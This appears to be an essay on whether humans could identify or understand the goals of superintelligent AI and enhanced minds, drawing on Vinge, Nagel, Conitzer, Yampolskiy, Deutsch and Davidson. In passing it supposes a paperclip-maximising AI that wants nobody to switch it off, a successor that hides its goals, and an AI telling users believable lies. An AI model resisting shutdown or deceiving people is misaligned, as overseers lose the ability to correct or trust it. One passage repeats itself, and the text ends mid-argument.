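# Would superintelligent successors have motives humans can understand?

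## What it means to understand the motives of a smarter mind

Philosophers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have long discussed minds far more capable than ours that might come from us: AI systems, people copied into computers, and people with technologically enhanced brains. They disagree about whether humans could understand what such minds want. Some think we couldn't understand the goals of a mind if it were sufficiently more intelligent than we are. Others think we still could, because of what reasoning is, because of how anything that pursues a goal has to behave, or because these minds would descend from us. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "understand", which can mean at least three things here.

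The best-known statement of the pessimistic view began as a problem in writing fiction. In 1962 Vernor Vinge, later a mathematician and prize-winning novelist, was in his last year of high school and wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls telling the plot to his younger sister, who was bored by everything except the chimpanzee on which the scientists first tried the device. He wrote about the chimpanzee instead and put off "the important story", the one with the human hero. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the result, "Bookworm, Run!". Norman the chimpanzee can call up the United States government's secret files, but readers can easily understand his motives. He has done something forbidden, thinks the humans will kill him for it, and runs away.

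Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about advanced AI, quotes Vinge's account of the one time he tried to write a story about a superhuman intelligence. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that this limit was general. Extrapolation breaks down when a writer tries to imagine an intelligence greater than his own, and Vinge expected it to break down for history too once such intelligences exist.

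Vinge made the claim in earnest in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He called its arrival a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to encounter it, as "an opaque wall across the future". In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he used the example of a time machine to explain how this change would differ from those brought by earlier inventions. If you brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, you could explain the place to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish, and after the singularity we would be in the goldfish's position.

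This claim is mostly about the future in general, and motives are only one part of that. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea with Vinge on a mailing list, and he reduced it to two propositions. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and the second was that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is much milder than an opaque wall. Hanson, an economist, complained that it came to little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

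Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, later separated the mild claim from the strong one in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). The mild claim is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind from anything that gadgets could bring about. The strong claim is that you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. Even the strong claim is about the intelligence's actions, and it leaves open whether we could know what it wanted.

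### Successors, and the gap between them and us

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. The mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" similarly in 1965, but a superintelligence need not be a machine. A successor is a more capable mind that comes from humans through building, copying, training or enhancement, or that comes from another such mind. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design machines better than itself. If he was right, most successors might have no human designer.

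In 1993 Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large network might "wake up" together with its users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as one superhuman intelligence. Finally, biologists might improve the brain directly. In the interview with Lightspeed he added a fifth route, which he found the most alien. All the networked microprocessors embedded in the world's objects might form a mind. Another route is uploading, which means copying a human brain into a computer. Vinge remarked in 1998 that uploading avoids most people's reasons for thinking superhuman intelligence is impossible.

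In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), the philosopher David Roden uses the term "wide descent" for the relation that would make both a microprocessor network and an enhanced person our descendants. He argues that biological descent is too narrow because it leaves out AI systems and uploads. He starts instead from the whole network of people, tools, languages, domestic animals and institutions in which human life goes on, which includes even toothbrushes. Anything that arises by a technical process from some part of this network is a wide descendant. Roden insists that the process need only alter us, not enhance us, since a descendant might gain powers for which we have no concept while losing others that we prize. ("Successor" is narrower than his term, because a successor must be more capable.) A wide descendant need not resemble us, and a mind could be one even if no human brain served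 as its model.

A successor with motives like ours would not necessarily be safe, and the motives we recognise most easily might be the ones we have most reason to fear. Vinge had hoped that enhancing humans would be a gentler route to superintelligence, but he came to suspect that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one that carries our evolutionary history of deadly competition.

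The capability gap is the difference in cognitive ability between an observer and the mind they observe. It can take three forms, which obstruct understanding in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls them speed, collective and quality superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, explains the distinction.

A mind may have the same thoughts as we do, only faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. A day for the jailers would be some 2,700 years for the prisoner. By Bostrom's figures, electronic components already run about ten million times faster than neurons, so a millionfold difference is not far-fetched. A human could understand any one of such a mind's thoughts, but no human could get through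 a record of them all.

A mind may also have more thoughts at once because it consists of many smaller intellects working together. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and concluded that large firms already do what no individual mind could. Still, everyone knows what a 747 is for. This kind of gap hides a project's details much more than its purpose, although even the directors of a large firm may disagree about its real aims.

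A smarter mind may also have thoughts of a kind that we cannot have. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach even one human insight in a thousand years. He called superiority of this kind "strong superhumanity", complained that most speculation ignores it, and based his own pessimism on it. Roden describes one form it might take. Humans have beliefs and desires that a sentence can express, such as the desire to vote for a certain candidate. He imagines successors that share a rich medium of thought without language and so no longer have beliefs and desires of this kind. If a desire is something that a sentence can express, it is hard to see what we could write down as the desires of such a mind.

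This last gap seems to be more than a difference in speed. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out every step of any computer program by hand, which is some reason to think that speed is the only difference. But they could do so without any idea of what the steps are about, and we lack that idea. Still, the three gaps are less separate in practice. Bostrom thinks that each kind of superintelligence could in time build the others, so a successor that began as a fast human might not stay one.

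### Goals, and three ways of understanding them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because getting it helps with something else. For most people, money is an instrumental goal and their children's flourishing is a final one. An observer may well recognise an agent's instrumental goals before its final ones. Arbital gives the example of an enormous alien machine. We might recognise its pipes and see that its superconducting cables are an efficient way to carry power. We could then conclude that someone very capable had built the machine to do something, without having any idea what.

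Understanding an agent's motives may mean any of three things. The agent may be predictable, meaning that an observer can forecast its particular actions. Its goal may be identifiable, meaning that an observer can state the goal correctly, even without being able to forecast the actions that serve it. Or its goal may be intelligible, meaning that a human can see what might make it worth wanting, even without sharing or approving of it. For example, most people find revenge intelligible, including many who would never take it.

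We can know what a mind wants without being able to predict its actions, or predict some of its actions without knowing what it wants. The usual example of the first is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers knew that it would try to win, but they could not foresee all its moves, since anyone who could do that could have played as well as it did. Hal Finney used insects to illustrate the second in his 1998 exchange with Hanson and Vinge. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, and its crude prediction is a good one because some people do chase butterflies. Lice and cockroaches benefit even more from their dealings with us. Finney drew the hopeful conclusion that we too might foresee some simple things about minds far beyond ours. He may be right, but a butterfly has no idea what a collector wants, and predictions that crude would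 leave us equally ignorant of a smarter mind's motives.

Intelligibility is easiest to isolate with a machine that wants only paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI. Suppose that a superintelligence controls a factory and has one final goal, that there be as many paperclips as possible. The goal is identifiable, since one short sentence states it. The machine's moves may be quite unpredictable. It might make nothing for ten years while it studied metallurgy, or politics, because some plan that we cannot follow yields more paperclips in the end. Its instrumental goals would look familiar enough: steel, electricity, money, nobody switching it off. The final goal would leave most people blank. We see the point of a paperclip when there are papers to hold together. We do not see the point of the ten-trillionth, in a world where the paper ran out long ago. (Whether a machine could be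 so clever and want only this depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.)

A small child is in nearly the opposite position, able to predict much of what a parent does but unable to identify many of the parent's goals. A three-year-old knows that bath time is followed by a story and then bed, that sweets aren't allowed before supper, and that a fall will bring a hug. But a child asked why the parent insists on the dentist or leaves the house every morning will give a wrong answer or none, because the goals, such as having sound teeth at forty or paying off a mortgage, involve things the child doesn't know about yet. The child could understand some of these goals if someone explained them. Children already mind pain, so they can see the point of a dentist who prevents it, but they would have to be older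 to understand the mortgage.

A child differs from a goldfish because the child will grow up and can understand later. Similarly, a goal that an observer has not yet worked out differs from an opaque one, which humans could not identify even with ample time and evidence. Vinge told Lightspeed that a friend in robotics thought the world after the singularity would be intelligible to those "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as the friend intended to do. Vinge agreed, though he wondered elsewhere whether a mind that had grown so much would still be the same person. This does not help people who stay as they are, unless those who become more intelligent can explain things to them.

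None of the three senses requires us to know what it is like to be the other mind. Roden also worries that a successor's experiences might be so unlike ours that we could not tell whether its life was worth living. This worry bears more on intelligibility than on the other two senses. For example, someone deaf from birth can correctly say that a friend crossed a continent to hear a string quartet, and predict that the friend will do it again next year, but may still feel that they don't understand the point of the trip.

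There are four main positions on whether humans could understand successors' motives, and they involve different senses of understanding. The opacity position is that humans could not identify a successor's goals if the gap between them were large enough, especially if the successor could have kinds of thoughts that humans can't. A second position is that a successor's motives would be intelligible, because any mind that reasons must act on reasons other reasoners can grasp. A third is that we can't predict a smarter agent's actions but can still identify its goals from how goal-seeking shapes outcomes. The inheritance position is that successors would carry over motives from the humans who built, trained or became them, so their goals would be intelligible as versions of our own.

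People who hold these four views would disagree about the paperclip machine. Someone who thinks that we can know goals from the structure of goal-seeking will see it as a good example of a mind we understand. Someone who thinks that reason makes minds intelligible will doubt that such an intelligent machine would go on wanting something so pointless. A defender of inheritance will ask who would have built it. A defender of opacity can object that we know what the machine wants only because we made up the example.

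## The case that a large gap in intelligence hides a mind's goals

The opacity position concerns goals that, unlike the making of paperclips, nobody could offer as an example. Its defenders therefore have to argue from the general relation between what a mind can think about and what it can want. Their argument goes like this:

1. A goal is about something, and an agent can want only what it can represent, meaning what it can think about in some way.
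2. A sufficiently more capable mind could represent things that no human could, however long the human studied them.
3. Such a mind could therefore have final goals about those things.
4. To identify a goal an observer has to state it correctly, and nobody can state what they can't represent.
5. So a sufficiently capable successor could have final goals that humans couldn't identify even with ample time and evidence.

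This shows only that a successor could have opaque goals. To conclude that it would, we need a reason to think that a mind that can think about more things comes to care about more things. Human history offers some support, since people have devoted years of their lives to constitutions, chess titles and proofs in number theory, and our distant ancestors had no concept of any of these. But a chess title may be a new way to get something our ancestors also wanted, such as the admiration of others. And a mind can learn a great deal without wanting anything new, as the paperclip machine does when it learns metallurgy.

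The argument also assumes that we could in principle write a goal as a statement about how things should be. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that if some aspects of reality are beyond us, we shouldn't think of them as facts or truths that we can't state. Roden's successors raise the same difficulty about goals, because they no longer have desires that a sentence can express. This difficulty would affect the argument's wording more than its strength, since humans could hardly state a goal if nobody could.

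### Whether anything lies beyond human concepts

Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether there is anything humans could never represent. The best-known argument that there might be is in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where Thomas Nagel attacks the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* that the word "possibly" makes this thesis quite permissive. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling, but they could learn to. For Nagel, something is beyond us only if no human could come to conceive of it without a dramatic improvement in their mental faculties.

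Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine. We can conceive of things that they never will, because they can't acquire the concepts. There might be beings who are to us as we are to these people, and they might conceive of things that we never could. The people with a mental age of nine would be wrong to conclude that nothing exists beyond what they can conceive, and it is hard to see why we would be right to conclude the same.

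Nagel's opponents think that we can't make sense of something wholly beyond us. To say that it exists, we have to apply our general concept of existence to it, and they hold that our general concepts reach no further than our more specific ones. They conclude that if we can say that a thing exists, we could also come to represent everything else about it. Nagel's examples suggest that this is false. But Edward objects that Nagel has explained only why it is natural to think it false, like someone who tries to refute determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. Nagel's opponents know that their view is surprising, and they hold it because of philosophical arguments that he needed to answer, such as Donald Davidson's argument that we could translate any truth stated in another language into our own.

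Edward then gives his own reason for thinking some things may be beyond us, which works even if Davidson is right. A child who knows the rules of chess is watching a game when one of the players resigns. The players tell her that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves. They explain how and show her on the board, but she can't follow. Suppose she will never be able to follow cases this hard. The explanation mentions only kings, moves and other things she knows about, so she doesn't lack a concept. Superior beings might similarly use our own vocabulary to state truths that none of us could understand.

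This example supports the claim that understanding has limits better than it supports the claim that goals can be opaque. The child can't see how the win would come about, but she knows that both players want to win. Her situation is like ours would be with a successor whose plans we can't follow. For the example to illustrate an opaque goal, we would have to imagine a goal so intricate that nobody could understand it, even though every word used to state it was familiar.

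A goal like that might simply be too long for us to state. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, separates facts that are too long for humans to state from facts that our minds couldn't represent even with unlimited time and memory. His example of the first kind is the distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other grain. There are about 10²⁴ grains, so no one will ever finish the list, but we know what it lists and could state any one distance. If a successor wanted the world's sand arranged according to such a list, no human could state its goal in full. We could still say what kind of goal it was and check any part of it, so calling it opaque would be misleading.

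Hofweber calls facts that our minds couldn't represent at all "ineffable". We can't give an example of a fact that is ineffable for us, but we can for other creatures. In a short piece for Oxford University Press (2017), he points out that a squirrel can't represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Gods or aliens might look down on us as we look down on squirrels.

Ineffability differs from ordinary ignorance. *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018) points out that we can at least ask whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* was odd or even, though we will never know. A successor that hid its goals well might leave us similarly ignorant, but a good spy might too, so this kind of secrecy doesn't need a large capability gap. If a successor's goal were ineffable, however, we couldn't even list it among the possibilities and look for evidence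 of it.

Humans might still be able to say something about a goal they couldn't state. Hofweber notes that people can say true things about a fact they can't state, such as that they can't state it, and that they might even be able to photograph it. Similarly, humans with no concept of what a successor was making could point at one of the objects and say that the successor wanted more of them. That would be worth knowing, but they would probably misjudge new cases, like a squirrel that saw people collecting banknotes and expected them to want leaves just as much.

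The Blog of the APA's *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2* (2017), by Hofweber, suggests why we never run into ineffable facts, if there are any. The part of reality that we can represent might be closed under cause and explanation, so that whenever we can represent an event, we can also represent its cause. (The whole numbers are similarly closed under addition and multiplication, because adding or multiplying them always gives another whole number.) Hofweber doesn't apply this to goals, but it would count against opaque ones. A successor's final goal would be among the causes of what it did, and it would surely do some things that we can represent, such as putting up buildings. We could then represent the goal as well.

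If a crisis keeps tourists away from a park in Athens, a squirrel there notices that there are fewer nuts but can't represent the reason. In *The View from Nowhere*, a talk on Nagel's book, Brierley is optimistic that humans can in principle know the causes of whatever they perceive, because our concepts come from things that affect us physically. A superintelligent successor would certainly affect us, but that may not be enough for us to understand it, since the crisis affects the squirrel too. It would be odd if humans were the first animals able to conceive of the causes of everything that happens to them.

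The philosopher Colin McGinn uses the term "cognitive closure" for the limit Nagel has in mind. A mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that thing. McGinn thinks humans are cognitively closed to the solution of the mind-body problem. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, that people might be able to represent an answer without ever feeling they understood it. Hofweber finds it unclear whether McGinn's limit is on what we can represent or on what we can understand, so McGinn's position leaves room for this reply. Nagel (1998) calls his own view of the mind-body problem close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism", because he blames our present concepts, which might improve.

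If humans could represent a successor's goals but never really understand them, we could identify the goals but wouldn't see the point of them. The goals would be opaque only if we couldn't represent them at all.

Some biological evidence suggests a limit on what we can represent. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) notes that the brain uses more energy per gram than any organ except the heart and the liver. Natural selection should therefore have given our ancestors only as much intelligence as they needed to live as social omnivores on the African savanna. If a complete science required an ability that was useless there, we probably don't have it.

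Wolpert adds a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species that has ever lived is unable to understand some part of our science. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all *n* cases observed so far have had some feature, the next one will have it with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With billions of species in the sample, we are almost certainly limited too.

The rule assumes that humans are a typical species, but we may not be, since we are the only one with a science. The argument from the energy that thinking requires also seems to prove too much, because nobody on the savanna needed particle physics and yet we have it. Wolpert sees this difficulty and spends much of his essay wondering how it happened. A review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books offers one answer. Someone making a stone axe would do better with a brain that could learn from any kind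 of evidence than with one that could learn only about axes. If our abilities are general in this way, the energy required might limit how much we can think about at once more than which subjects we can think about. The reviewer still accepts Nagel's main point, and says that we may be as unable to grasp a more advanced physics as a dog is to understand calculus.

A reader could accept all this and still doubt that successors will have opaque goals. Wolpert and the reviewer think we might be missing parts of nature. Those parts could make a successor's final goals opaque to us only if the successor wanted something involving them for its own sake.

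### Ants who give orders

No human can describe an option that humans could never think of, so Conitzer (2025), in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, puts humans in the place of the superintelligence and ants in the place of humans. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, meaning that the humans do what the ants would want, as judged by the ants' own concepts. He then writes seven short fictional memoirs by humans living under different versions of this arrangement.

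In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ant colonies and run to spear any anteater that comes near. When the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans keep building bridges, because they have never studied disease and no ant could have told them to.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and they get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. So they have covered much of the land with anteater farms. They drop each anteater beside some ants and spear it immediately, although sometimes it eats many ants first. The ants can't complain about the farms because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

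Conitzer then tries to prevent this. In the fifth memoir, the humans may act on theories that the ants don't understand, but only in ways that the ants can recognise. The humans know that a fungus is killing the colony. They can lead an infected ant away, but they can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided, controversially, that some ants would probably like to travel at near light speed so they could watch other colonies develop faster. The narrator is a lowly engineer who works on the spaceship.

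Conitzer explicitly asks whether we could sensibly instruct a mind whose options go beyond our concepts. He sets aside whether such a mind would want to follow instructions. His stories therefore take the humans' motives as given and look at how the humans act on them. The ants mostly fail to understand the humans' means, such as a farm or an antifungal. This is a good reason to expect not to understand a successor's plans, but a much weaker reason to expect not to understand its goals.

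The anteater farms do support something close to opacity, though. An ant that watched the humans in the second memoir kill every anteater that appeared might reasonably conclude that they wanted to protect ants. It would be wrong, but it could find this out only by understanding where the anteaters came from, which it can't do. The ants might well be able to represent the humans' real goal, killing anteaters near the colony, and still be unable to tell it from the goal they hoped for. Similarly, a successor's goal might be quite simple and still escape us because the evidence that would identify it involved things we can't represent. If this can happen, the opacity argument doesn't need exotic goals.

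The Council's members are far cleverer than ants and still can't agree on what ants would want. Conitzer doubts that the question even has an answer, since ants that could understand spaceships would no longer be much like ants. But the Council is struggling to identify preferences that the ants don't have, so its difficulty is little evidence about whether a weaker mind could identify a stronger mind's actual goals.

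Under the heading "Not much further to go", Conitzer considers the objection that successors will never be as far above us as we are above ants. A superintelligence might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. If so, we could still follow what was going on, with effort and some help.

Conitzer finds two possible reasons for this view. The first is that human intelligence might already be close to a peak that designs like ours can't go much beyond, but he thinks this is implausible because humans appeared so recently. The second is that language and culture might let us keep learning without limit. Conitzer finds this more plausible, and the physicist David Deutsch has defended a strong version of it, but it requires that nothing important be fundamentally beyond what our brains can learn. Conitzer doesn't see how anyone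 could be confident of that. He suggests that quantum physics is some evidence against it, because a century after the theory's invention we have made little progress towards understanding it intuitively.

Quantum physics seems to support Vlerick and Boudry more than Conitzer. Physicists can write the theory down, teach it and use it to make very accurate predictions, so they can evidently represent it. If a successor's goals were like quantum mechanics, we could state them but would find them baffling. Conitzer's answer is still a reasonable ground for doubt, because he doesn't need to show that anything is beyond us, only that nobody has ruled it out.

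### What the impossibility proofs are about

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have gone further and proved limits on what we can know about smarter minds. Whether his results support the view that smarter minds' goals would be hidden from us depends on what exactly the results cover.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, "even if we know terminal goals of the system" (its final goals). His proof generalizes the point about Deep Blue by arguing that anyone who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise that it is smarter than any human.

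Being able to predict a decision may not make you as smart as whoever made it. Someone with a copy of the system and a faster computer could predict its decisions by running the copy, without being any smarter. Even if the proof works, it rules out only perfect prediction, and Yampolskiy says that forecasts better than chance remain possible. The proof also doesn't show that goals are hidden, since it allows from the start that we might know them. Yampolskiy does say that people may know a system's goal only in some vague form, such as making the world better, but he offers no proof that they couldn't know more.

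In a companion paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that a superintelligence couldn't explain some of its decisions in a way that was both fully accurate and comprehensible. He also argues that no human could completely understand some of the accurate explanations. His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. If it reports all hundred with their weights, the explanation is useless to the applicant. If it reports only the two most important, the explanation is simple but inaccurate, because the other ninety-eight also contributed and might have changed the result.

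To show that this problem is general, Yampolskiy treats explanation as a kind of compression, since a useful explanation has to be shorter than a full description of how the system reached its decision. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* zeros and ones but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so any method that shortens every string of length *N* must give at least two of them the same short version, which loses information. If the full description of a decision is a string that can't be shortened, the decision has no accurate explanation shorter than that description.

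His argument about comprehension relies more on comparisons. We tell five-year-olds a simplified story about where babies come from because they couldn't follow the real one, and he thinks that the gap between a superintelligence and an adult may be larger. He expects a barrier to human understanding at concepts that require an IQ above 250, as nobody has ever scored so high. (IQ scores compare people with other people, so this number can't mean very much.)

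Both of these claims are about decisions, and a goal can be much simpler than the decisions that serve it. An exact explanation of why a chess program gave up its queen might run to thousands of pages, but the program's goal would still just be to win. The compression argument would apply to a goal only if the goal were long and patternless, like a list of the distances between grains of sand. Such a goal would be too long for us to state, which, as we have seen, is different from being beyond our concepts. *Impossibility Theorems in AI*, a list by one of Yampolskiy's co-authors, gives definitions of unpredictability, unexplainability and incomprehensibility, none of which covers identifying goals.

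### What dogs and chimpanzees make of us

Much of the case that a large gap in intelligence hides a mind's goals rests on comparisons with animals, but animals understand more about human goals than these comparisons suggest. A dog often knows that its owner is about to go for a walk before the owner has picked up the lead, though it might only be predicting what the owner will do. Psychologists have therefore studied cases in which a person fails to achieve their goal, so that the animal can't infer the goal from the result.

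In an experiment that Josep Call and colleagues published in 2004, a person offered food to chimpanzees but didn't hand it over. Sometimes the person was unwilling and teased them with it, and sometimes the person was trying but clumsy. The chimpanzees got no food either way, but they made more of a fuss and left sooner when the person was unwilling. Britta Schünemann and colleagues ran a similar experiment with dogs in 2021. An experimenter fed dogs treats through a gap in a transparent screen, then either pulled a treat back on purpose, dropped it by accident, or found the gap blocked. The dogs could walk round the screen to get the treat, and they waited longer to do so when the experimenter had pulled it back on purpose.

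The animals may have been responding to how the person moved, without any idea of what the person intended. Even if they did grasp the intention, it was to give them food or withhold it, and dogs and chimpanzees also care about food. No one expects a dog to work out that its owner wants to finish a doctorate. Animals seem to recognise our goals when these involve things that matter in their own lives, and to miss the others altogether. This is roughly what we would expect if the opacity argument were right. It suggests that a successor's motives would be partly hidden from us, so we might see that it wanted electricity without ever learning why.

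Unlike these animals, we have language. We can combine old words to describe things we have never come across, and we can ask about what we don't understand. But Wolpert thinks that human language is severely limited, and that our mathematics may share its limits because we have to formulate it in language. He may be right, but even a limited language is much more than a dog has. Nagel's people with a mental age of nine are a better model of our position, since they can talk.

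Someone with a mental age of nine can correctly say that their sister wants to prove a theorem in topology, if she has told them. They will know that it has to do with mathematics and shapes, that it is hard, and that she will be pleased if she succeeds. Ants could never learn even this much about our goals. Similarly, a successor that was willing to talk could name its goal and give us a rough idea of it, even if the goal involved concepts that no human could acquire. Whether we would then have identified the goal depends on how much understanding we require. We would also be relying on the successor's honesty, and Yampolskiy points out that an advanced AI could tell its users highly believable lies. If the sister were really working on something else, a person who couldn't learn any topology would have a hard time finding out.

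## The case that reason makes every mind intelligible

People who think that reason makes every mind intelligible deny that an ordinary adult could ever be unable to understand another mind, however clever it was. On their view, the adult would never be in the position of someone with a mental age of nine who has to take their sister's word about topology. They argue for this in quite different ways, and their arguments support different senses of "understand".

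### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes the most ambitious claim, that humans can understand anything that can be explained. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If Rees means only that our brains are too slow or have too little memory, Deutsch replies that we can make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If Rees means that no such help would ever be enough, Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, and that such a claim is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

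The point about speed and memory comes from the theory of computation. A computer is universal if it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) notes that some universal Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols, have fewer than two dozen rules. People can learn and follow such rules, which the paper argues they couldn't do unless they were universal themselves. If all thinking is computation, as Deutsch (2019) holds in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, then a human brain can think anything that a superintelligence can, given enough time and memory.

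Those limits are large. Suppose a machine takes 10¹⁵ steps a second, and a person with a pencil retraces them at one step a second without sleeping. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so retracing one second of the machine's activity would take 10¹⁵ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) years, or about 32 million years. If each step needs one symbol and a page holds 3,000 symbols, the record would fill about 330 billion pages.

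Deutsch's reply to numbers like these is that any technology that makes a machine think faster could also speed up our own thinking. A person with a computer as fast as the machine could get through that second of the machine's thinking in a second. But the person would only be watching the computer take the steps.

It is also unclear whether the 32 million years would produce understanding. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of passages from the book, one commenter imagines using an endless notebook and unlimited time to compute a value of the Ackermann function, whose values grow extraordinarily fast. The commenter argues that this would bring them no closer to understanding the result, because understanding something means fitting it into a picture of the world and forming opinions about it. Another commenter mentions John Searle's Chinese room, in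 which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word of the language.

So someone could retrace a mind's steps without understanding it. The person with the pencil could have a perfect record of what the machine did in that second and still not know what it wanted, while someone who had read a one-line description of its goal might know.

Deutsch can accept this because he thinks humans are not just universal computers but universal explainers, able to explain anything that anyone can. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all thinking beings create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. He concludes that we need traditionally human concepts, such as culture, creativity, disobedience and morality, to understand any of them, and he calls them all people.

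If Deutsch is right, we could identify a successor's goals and probably understand them, since we could follow its reasons for having them. But we couldn't predict its future goals. He points out that an artificial general intelligence, his term for a machine that can really think, might decide in the middle of a chess game to aim for the most interesting position instead of a win. He regards objectives as ideas like any others, which a thinker keeps changing, and nobody could prove from such a machine's initial state what it will never think.

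The theory of computation shows that people can follow any set of rules, as the man in the Chinese room does, but it doesn't show that we are universal explainers. Nor does the fact that we have never met an explanation we couldn't think of, because, as someone remarks in the online discussion, we couldn't think of such an explanation if there were one.

Deutsch's charge that Rees is appealing to the supernatural doesn't settle the matter either. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* replies that Rees has the more scientific view, because natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This has the same weakness as Wolpert's argument about the savanna, since we understand a lot about black holes. But Rees has a simpler answer, which is that an explanation can exist even if humans can't grasp it, just as quantum theory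 is a natural explanation even though chimpanzees can't understand it.

Deutsch would say that chimpanzees don't explain anything, whereas humans have already made the jump to explaining everything. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Patel asked whether this was true of all humans. He said that more than a fifth of American adults in a national survey were at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thinks that they could, unless they had brain damage, but they would first have to learn a great deal and want to learn it. He mentions a man who would love to speak Mandarin but will never go through with learning it. Patel objected that identical twins brought up in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that differences between people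 lie in their brains. Deutsch replied that the families might be responding to some shared trait that nobody has thought to measure.

He then said that even an ape could have a human intellect if somebody made intricate enough changes to its neurons. I think this damages his argument more than anything else in the interview.

In the same interview Deutsch said that even an ape could have a human intellect, given intricate enough changes to its neurons. This may weaken his argument more than anything else he said, because if an ape's brain could run the same program as ours, having a universal brain doesn't guarantee that its owner can explain anything. Deutsch believes that humans already have the program an ape would need, and that no better one exists. He may be right, but that doesn't follow from the mathematics of universal computers.

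*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) conjectures something similar about neural networks. It defines "alien concepts" as concepts that affect what a network computes but that humans fundamentally can't comprehend. Under its Principle of Explanatory Optimism, no important alien concepts exist. Given enough time, good concise explanations, memory devices and other tools, we could understand everything important about how an intelligence behaves. Under a weaker version, we could understand most of it, though not necessarily all. That difference is considerable for motives. The paperclip machine spends nearly all of its first ten years on metallurgy and politics, and someone could understand all of that work without learning its purpose.

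### Minds that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) asks what it would take for us to recognise a mind. He argues against the idea that different peoples, or scientists of different periods, might organise their experience so differently that neither could translate what the other said. He wasn't discussing superintelligence, but if his argument works, nothing we could recognise as having beliefs and desires could be completely unintelligible to us.

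We can't work out what a stranger's words mean without knowing something about what the stranger believes, and we can't learn those beliefs in any detail without knowing what the words mean. If we start with neither, we have to assume that most of the stranger's beliefs are true by our own standards, and then match the sentences the stranger accepts to the circumstances in which the stranger accepts them. Davidson's example is a friend who watches a ketch sail past and admires the handsome "yawl", which is a boat with its smaller mast in a different position. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, we conclude that he uses the word differently from us, rather than that he is mistaken about where the mast is.

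Philosophers call this policy the principle of charity. Davidson thinks we have no choice about following it, because we can't find mistakes in what someone says or believes until we have interpreted them. He concludes that we could never be entitled to judge that someone else's concepts or beliefs were utterly unlike ours.

On this view, we could largely identify a successor's goals, because we couldn't say it had goals at all without interpreting much of what it said. We could also partly understand those goals, because we would be interpreting the successor as a creature that mostly makes sense.

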